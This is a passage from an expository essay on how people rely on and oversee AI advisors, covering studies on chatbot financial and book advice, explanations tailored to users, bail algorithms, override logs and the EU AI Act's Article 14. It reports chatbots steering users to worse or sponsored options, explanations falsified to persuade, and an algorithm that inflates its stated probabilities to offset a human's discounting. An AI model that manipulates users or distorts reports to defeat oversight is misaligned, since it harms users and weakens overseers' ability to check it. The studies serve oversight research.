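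Most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart. The chart therefore changed what people believed about the assistant, not the assistant itself, and some of them relied on it less. A perceived mismatch in values should have this effect, but a general reminder that the AI has a point of view might have it too. No group saw a chart about something else, such as the AI's spelling, to help tell these explanations apart.

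### Disclosing who profits

A commission on the product someone is about to buy should be harder to overlook than a value described in a bar chart, which may seem to have little to do with a request for leave.

In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, investors decided how much of a regular income of 100 to put into a fund each period. They then chose between two providers that tracked the same index. One charged 2 for each purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 and 3%. What an investor ends up with is proportional to

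(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

With 50 invested each period, this gives 43.7 for the provider with the cheaper purchases and 42.7 for the other. With 100 invested, it gives 89.2 and 91.2, so the second provider is better. The market multiplies both figures by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which provider is better for a given investor.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. The next table shows how many did so after talking to an advisor that promoted one of the two.

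| Advisor | Advisor promoted the better provider | Advisor promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |
| Financial advisor, interest disclosed | 82% | 38% |

The disclosure made almost no difference to the chatbot's influence. With about 300 investors in each group, the disclosure may still have protected up to about 9 in 100 of those whom the chatbot steered towards the worse provider, but probably not many more. Human financial advisors were nearly as effective as the chatbot at promoting the worse provider, which suggests that skill in arguing mattered more than whether the advisor was a machine.

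The investors knew that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. Much like someone who doesn't know a program's γ, they couldn't tell in which direction to correct. They could, however, have ignored the recommendation and compared the fees. A random draw decided which provider the chatbot promoted, so the recommendation contained no information about which provider was better.

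Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did disclose which books a chatbot was promoting. They secretly picked a random fifth of a catalogue as "sponsored", then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose one book to keep. Of those who used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one. Of those who used a chatbot told to promote sponsored books, 61% did. When the same chatbot came with a warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of them, 55.5% chose one, which was not a statistically significant reduction from 61%.

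Many people seem not to have connected the labels with the advice. Afterwards, all participants could swap their book for $1. The researchers then explained which books the chatbot had promoted and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along.

But choosing a sponsored book may not have been a mistake. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others, and a reader could still like the sound of a book knowing that its publisher had paid for the recommendation. In the fund experiment, one option was plainly worse, but investors weren't told which fund paid the bank a commission. A stronger test would include a plainly worse fund and tell investors which fund paid the commission. They would then have a reason to discount the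 chatbot's advice when it recommended that fund and to believe it when it recommended the other.

The evidence so far is not encouraging for rules that rely on disclosure. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has generally required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but as Greubel and colleagues point out, this doesn't reveal whose interests the system serves. They propose that financial firms check what the system recommends. A firm could not recommend a product that was worse than an equivalent one in all circumstances, unless it documented a fact about the client that made the product the better choice. In the US, brokers already cannot satisfy their duty to act in a customer's best interest by disclosure alone.

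### Explanations that match the user's own criteria

The writing experiment made an AI seem to have particular values without changing the AI. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) made an AI seem to reason like its user without changing its advice. Their 167 participants worked on three kinds of prediction: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether a person would want to date someone again.

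The participants first made predictions without help, which allowed the researchers to estimate how much each person relied on each piece of information. The participants then received the AI's predictions with explanations of what had mattered most. The researchers altered the explanations by mixing the AI's real criteria with the participant's:

weight shown = (1 − α) × AI's weight + α × participant's weight

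Suppose education accounts for 30% of the AI's prediction about income but 80% of the participant's own. When α is 0, the explanation is accurate and shows 30%. When α is 0.75, it shows 67.5%, and when α is 1, it repeats the participant's own criteria. The participants did not know about this until the end.

For income and dating, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher. For dating, even an α of 0.25 was enough. For reoffending, the altered explanations did not detectably change people's decisions, but people trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it.

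The accuracy view explains the extra agreement at least as well as the idea that people want a machine to share their values. What predicts a stranger's income is a question of fact, and someone who believes that education matters most will think an AI that stresses education is more likely to be right.

After learning about the alterations, 72% of participants disapproved of them for high-stakes decisions, and 95% said that disclosure was necessary for those decisions. Participants also wanted disclosure in tasks where they found the alterations more acceptable. But disclosure may not cancel the effect, since the "Sponsored" labels did little.

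### Giving the machine the user's preferences

Changing the machine itself doesn't require people to absorb a disclosure. Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people use an algorithm more when they have even a little control over its output. But slight control can't correct a large difference in aims. If an investor should hold 30% in stocks and the program recommends 75%, being able to change that by 5 percentage points helps little. The control may still lead the investor to use the program more, even though the mismatch is almost as large.

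A more thorough remedy is to have the machine learn what the user wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 296 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then described their preferences in written instructions to an AI that would make similar choices for them. They could look at their earlier choices while writing. Later they chose from 13 new pairs themselves. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's earlier choices and another copy the written instructions, then counted how often each matched the person's choices in the new pairs.

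The researchers analysed 267 participants after excluding people whose instructions were uninformative or contained pasted text. The AI given past choices matched participants 74% of the time, and the AI given written instructions matched them 71% of the time. An AI given no information about the person matched them 65% of the time, so neither method added much. Two well-chosen past choices were as useful as the written instructions.

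The problem was mostly in how people wrote their instructions, which averaged 239 characters. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, another copy of Claude that followed them matched people 73% of the time.

Some people's preferences are also hard to put into words. A person might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, which should not change the person's choice under the standard theory of rational choice. No single γ describes someone who chooses this way. Three quarters of participants showed at least one pattern like this. The more of these patterns a person showed, the worse both AIs did, particularly the one with written instructions.

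Before the new lotteries, each participant chose which of the two AIs should act for them. Excluding those whom both AIs matched equally well, 56% chose the one that matched them better, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most chose the AI they believed was at least as good as the other, but their beliefs were inaccurate. Those who preferred the AI with their instructions thought it matched them better, but on average it matched them worse. People can misjudge how well a machine shares their preferences even when they supplied those preferences themselves.

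The experiment doesn't show whether a better match makes people more willing to rely on a machine, because participants had to pick one of the two AIs and could not make the decision themselves. They also chose without seeing either AI at work.

Guessing preferences from a description of the user is riskier still. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had small language models classify the risk attitudes of 400 fictional people. One model, Llama 3 8B, classified 94.5% of the women as risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. Liu and colleagues then used labels produced in this way to train models to match a given person's risk attitude. Women are somewhat more cautious than men on average, but a system trained this way could give a bold woman advice meant for a cautious one, creating the mismatch that the training was meant to remove.

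### Raising reliance and making it appropriate

Companies that deploy these systems often want people to follow the advice more, but users need to follow it when it serves their own ends and reject it when it doesn't. An intervention can increase how often people follow the advice without making them better at choosing which advice to follow.

Explanations had roughly this effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). When the AI was right, participants followed it 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. When it was wrong, they correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If both differences are real, explanations help when the AI is usually right. They would add about 3 correct decisions per 100 with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and subtract about 1 per 100 with an AI that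 is right only 20% of the time, as a system with a hostile aim might be.

Matching explanations to what users already believe is riskier, because a matched explanation is equally agreeable whether the AI's prediction is right or wrong. It doesn't help people tell the two apart, and it can make wrong advice more persuasive. Yang and colleagues also found that matching made participants more uniformly susceptible to the AI's advice. The decision aids that made humanlike mistakes posed a similar risk, since people were more likely to accept their incorrect advice.

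Lower reliance isn't automatically better either. People who saw the writing assistant's values took fewer words from it, although most of its suggestions had no bearing on those values. The group that saw only the chart wrote texts that resembled one another less than those of people who saw no chart, which is a gain if the aim is to write in one's own voice. But the texts in the other two groups resembled one another more, and people who became warier of the AI may have rejected good phrases.

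When values differ, an exactly right forecast doesn't by itself justify relying more on the advice. The cautious investor from the earlier example holds 20% in stocks, and a bolder program recommends 75%. If the program's forecast is right, the investor should hold 30%. In the model behind the portfolio formula, the loss from holding the wrong share grows with the square of the error. An investor who ignores the program is 10 points away from the best share. One who moves halfway to the recommendation holds 47.5%, which is 17.5 points away, and the loss is about three times as large. A truthful campaign to convince this investor that the program forecasts well could therefore do harm. Disclosing the program's γ as well would let the investor work out the forecast and stop at 30%.

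## What discounting means for human oversight

A judge, loan officer or safety engineer who overrides a machine is deciding for other people, while an investor who ignores a program's advice mostly risks their own money. Organisations and lawmakers count on such overseers to catch the machine's mistakes. The right response to an override depends on the reason for it. An overseer who underestimates the machine's accuracy may need better information about its record. That information can't settle whose ranking should count if the overseer ranks the outcomes differently than the machine does.

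### The same probabilities and different decisions

Suppose software estimates the chance that a pump at a chemical plant is about to fail and recommends whether to shut it down, but an engineer makes the final decision. A needless shutdown is a false alarm, and an unprevented failure is a miss. The engineer should shut the pump down whenever the chance of failure exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times worse, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the software's designers treated the mistakes as equally bad but the engineer thinks a miss is nine times worse, the engineer will disagree with the software's recommendation for every pump whose chance of failure is between 0.1 and 0.5, even if the engineer accepts all of its probability estimates.

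An audit that only counts correct decisions can't show whether overriding the software was better than following it. Suppose 100 pumps in the disputed range have an average 30% chance of failure. The software recommends leaving them all running, and the engineer shuts them all down. If the probabilities are right, 30 of the pumps would have failed, so the audit records 70 human errors and 30 machine errors. The engineer considers a failure nine times as bad as a needless shutdown. By that standard, the 30 failures from following the software would have been as bad as 270 needless shutdowns, and the overrides caused only 70. If a failure is no worse than a needless shutdown, following the software would have done less harm than the overrides, but the audit would record the same errors.

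Better forecasts would reduce the disagreement without changing anyone's values. As the software improves, more of its probabilities move close to 0 or 1, where both thresholds lead to the same decision. Differences in aims therefore matter most when its forecasts are uncertain.

*Signal detection theory* separates an overseer's ability to tell danger from safety from the amount of evidence the overseer needs before acting. It calculates both from the hit rate (the share of failing pumps the engineer shuts down) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound pumps the engineer shuts down):

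sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A lower c means the overseer acts on less evidence. The table compares two engineers who each check 100 failing pumps and 100 sound ones.

| | Neutral engineer | Cautious engineer |
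|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | −1 |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 74% |
| Total cost if the mistakes are equally bad | 32 | 52 |
| Total cost if a miss is nine times worse | 160 | 68 |

The two are equally good at recognising a failing pump. The cautious engineer is right less often, but causes less than half as much damage if a missed failure is nine times worse than a false alarm.

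How software presents its output can change an overseer's threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group worked without AI. Three groups got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, presented alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

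Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who got recommendations had lower thresholds than people who had no AI, by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design. (The two engineers in the table differ by 1.) The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold.

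Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because an evaluation that measured only accuracy would miss it. The shift was not necessarily harmful, since the baseline threshold in their statistical model was 1.16, so people who got recommendations probably still demanded more evidence than a neutral observer would. But a plant that hires an engineer for their caution would want to know if its software was changing the engineer's threshold.

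### Judges and risk scores

In Virginia, judges who sentence people for serious crimes see a score that predicts reoffending, along with a sentencing recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed judges' sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, according to *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), a summary of a talk by Stevenson. The state had explicitly said that the scores were meant to lower prison populations.

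The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges had other objectives. This is plausible, because a sentence is also a punishment, and a judge may think a teenager is likely to reoffend but not very blameworthy. But a consistent mistake can produce the same pattern. A judge may be lenient with teenagers because he or she wrongly believes they are less likely to reoffend. Some judges may also have misunderstood the score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

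Bail decisions allow a cleaner test because the law limits the judge's aims. In deciding whether a defendant goes free before trial, a judge may consider only what is relevant to the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations.

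Their method removes differences in threshold by comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compare the misconduct among those 80 with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's recommendations, but agrees with it about who is riskier, would release the same 80 people and have the same misconduct rate. A different misconduct rate means that the judge ranked the defendants better or worse than the algorithm did.

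Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used misconduct among the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate what detained defendants would have done.

The overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

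For most of these judges, then, the overrides look like errors. A judge with unusual aims, such as one who worries much more about violent crime than about missed court dates, could still look like a bad forecaster. To check for this, Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crime, only missed court dates, or the estimated social cost of each kind of misconduct, and found similar results each time.

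Private information seems to explain why the best judges did better. They overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not use, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

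Judges may also follow a recommendation because they expect less blame if the decision goes wrong. Consistent with this, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases.

### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

Overseers who override a machine because its values differ from theirs should override a discriminatory system more often than a fair one, if they object to discrimination and can see it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a generic AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair.

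The participants presumably knew nothing about the applicants beyond what the experiment provided, so private information can hardly explain the overrides. Their own aims and prejudices did affect their decisions. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not stop people's existing biases from influencing those decisions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to hope that human oversight will catch a machine's discrimination.

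The participants may still have cared about fairness, because discrimination is hard to see one case at a time. A recommendation to reject a particular woman may look reasonable, and the pattern may become clear only when someone compares hundreds of decisions about women and men. An overseer who sees only individual cases could want equal treatment and still have no reason to override any one recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends separate layers of oversight. One person might check decisions as they happen, while another examines results from several days or weeks.

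### When a human check improves decisions

Even an overseer with useful information can make decisions worse. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an organisation that sees an algorithm's prediction and either acts on it or leaves the decision to a human who has additional information. Leaving the decision to the human helps only if the organisation would make the same choice as the human if it had that information too.

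The pump example shows why. This time the plant's owners think a missed failure is nine times worse than a needless shutdown, so their threshold is 0.1. The engineer, who has to do the repairs, has a threshold of 0.5. The engineer inspects each pump, and the result raises or lowers the estimated chance of failure. The table gives the owners' expected cost per pump, counting a needless shutdown as 1 and a missed failure as 9.

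| Software's estimate | Chance of failure after inspection | Cost if the owners always shut the pump down | Cost if the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.90 |

In the first row, the inspection moves the estimate below both thresholds or above both, so the owners would always agree with the engineer's decision. In the second row, an estimate of 0.2 leads the engineer to keep running a pump that the owners would shut down. The human check can help only if the two possible estimates are further apart than the two thresholds. In the last row, the engineer would have shut the pump down without an inspection. The inspection makes the outcome worse for the owners because it sometimes gives the engineer a reason to leave the pump running.

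A rule that always requires a human decision can therefore do harm, as Xu points out. The alternative is to leave only some decisions to people. Child protection services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, use an algorithm to score reports of maltreatment. Reports with scores above certain levels go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the rest after seeing the score and the other information.

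The model assumes that everyone knows the human's preferences, and it measures success by the organisation's aims. If the owners' threshold were 0.5 because they cared too little about the neighbours, and the engineer's were 0.1, the model would treat the engineer's extra caution as a loss, even though the neighbours would see that caution as the reason to have an engineer.

### Algorithms that allow for the human

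An organisation that dislikes its employees' overrides could also design its algorithm to counteract them. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a loan manager who underweights high probabilities. When the algorithm reports that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, the manager acts as if the chance were 67%. An algorithm that has learned this habit can report 94% instead, and the manager then acts as if the chance were 80%, which is the algorithm's actual estimate.

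Under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can learn from past decisions how a manager discounts its advice, even if its earlier recommendations were honest. Xu and Dean suggest that using this information could correct the manager's errors or prejudices. But the same method would also cancel justified caution, and a system with aims of its own could use it to exaggerate enough to offset any predictable discounting.

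If the manager notices the exaggeration and adjusts for it, the problem becomes cheap talk, as with the salesperson on commission. The machine no longer controls the decision, but the manager learns only a range that contains the best one. An auditor could detect the exaggeration more directly by checking outcomes, since only 80% of the applicants with a reported 94% chance of repaying would repay.

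A machine whose preferences differ from the human's can sometimes be more helpful than one whose preferences match. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who is choosing among three routes. She picks the best one 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best for it the other 10%. A map app that shares her true preferences and shows her the top two routes leaves her with the same 10% chance of a mistake. An app that wrongly ranks the worst route above the second-best shows her the best and the worst, so she always picks the best.

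The app helps because its mistake removes the option that tempts Alice. If the app had left out the best route instead, she could not have chosen it. This suggests a limit to the value of making an overseer's tools agree with the overseer. A system with different priorities may catch what the overseer would miss, as long as it does not hide the option the overseer should choose.

### Discounting as a safeguard and as a source of bias

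If a system has the wrong aims, an overseer who gives its advice little weight limits the damage. This is the best argument for tolerating some discounting that looks excessive in an accuracy audit. Designers may not know that their system's aims are wrong, and people often fail to notice a hidden aim, so a habit of discounting its advice could help even when the overseer cannot say what is wrong.

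But indiscriminate resistance also blocks good recommendations. Suppose 5 of every 100 recommendations are harmful and an overseer rejects 30 of the 100 at random. On average, this blocks 1.5 harmful recommendations and 28.5 good ones. Whatever share the overseer rejects, random rejection does more good than harm only if the benefit of blocking a harmful recommendation is more than 19 times the loss from blocking a good one. An overseer who can recognise even some of the harmful recommendations does much better.

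Overseers who are free to override a machine can also act on their own prejudices. A cautious engineer who demands little evidence of danger protects the plant, but a loan officer can use the same discretion to demand more evidence of creditworthiness from women than from men. Comparing thresholds is one way to distinguish caution from prejudice, because someone who is cautious on principle should apply the same threshold to everyone in the same situation, while a prejudiced overseer's threshold will vary with the applicant's group. The comparison works only if the probabilities are equally accurate for each group.

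Whose threshold should prevail depends partly on who has the authority to set it. The law limited the aims the bail judges could pursue, so only better predictions could justify their departures from the algorithm. A sentencing judge has more freedom to weigh blame as well as risk, and some departures in Virginia may have been what the public wants from a judge.

### Accepting too much

Overseers can also be too trusting, particularly when a machine knows more than they do. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways that people or weaker AI systems can reliably check stronger ones. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple methods on difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

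In their first experiment, 192 people answered four questions, discussed each with an older OpenAI model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its answers were right 75% of the time, while people were right 71% of the time after talking to it, so they would have done better to copy it. They had some ability to detect its mistakes. On average, the discussion multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. But they still usually moved towards its wrong answers.

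In the second experiment, which gave people more time and better tools, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. After the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The same was true of participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms three true statements in a wrong answer may also become more confident in its conclusion.

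A comparison group of ten people did the research without AI and was right 73% of the time, about the same as those who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment. With so few people this could be luck, but seeing the answer first might have kept some good researchers from finding their own.

One method in the first experiment showed some promise. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Overall they were no more accurate than the rest, but they were more accurate when the model was wrong. The models in these experiments are old, and a stronger system would probably contradict itself less often, so overseers would lose one of the clues that participants used.

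These questions had right answers, so the over-trust was about facts. An overseer could be too quick to accept a machine's factual claims and too quick to reject its priorities, or the reverse. A single measure of reliance would average the two errors, making the overseer's reliance look reasonable.

### Article 14 and what an override log should record

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

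- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

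Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets its start date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

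Article 14 mentions relying too much on a system but not relying on it too little. It also lets overseers override the system but doesn't specify how they should weigh false alarms against misses. A company could comply by giving a capable engineer a stop button, and never discover that the engineer's threshold was 0.1 and the software's was 0.5.

A log of overrides could show this, but only if it recorded more than the recommendation, the decision and the outcome. It would also need the machine's probability, the overseer's own probability, any relevant facts the machine lacked, and the trade-off the overseer thinks is right, for example that a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm. The table shows how these entries could help to explain an override.

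| What the log shows | Likely reason for the override | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different probabilities, no additional facts | Doubt about the machine's accuracy | Whose probabilities better match the outcomes |
| Different probabilities, with a fact the machine lacked | Private information | Whether such facts really do predict the outcome |
| Same probability, different trade-off | Different aims | Which trade-off the law or the organisation has chosen |
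| Same probability and trade-off, different decision | An unstated aim, dislike of the machine or fear of blame | Whether the pattern depends on who is affected or who is watching |

The log should include the decisions where the overseer agreed with the machine, since an overseer who accepts too much leaves few overrides to examine. It should also allow comparisons across many cases, to help reveal discrimination. Some outcomes will be missing. If the engineer shuts a pump down, for example, nobody learns for certain whether it would have failed. Randomly assigning similar cases to different overseers would help with this problem, as it did in the bail study.

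Overseers should write down their own probability before they see the machine's, as participants do in a judge-advisor experiment. This takes time and does not prevent over-trust, since participants in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues stated a probability first and still moved towards wrong answers. The entries may also be dishonest, because an overseer who expects a manager to read the log has a reason to invent a fact that the machine lacked, or to stop overriding the machine.
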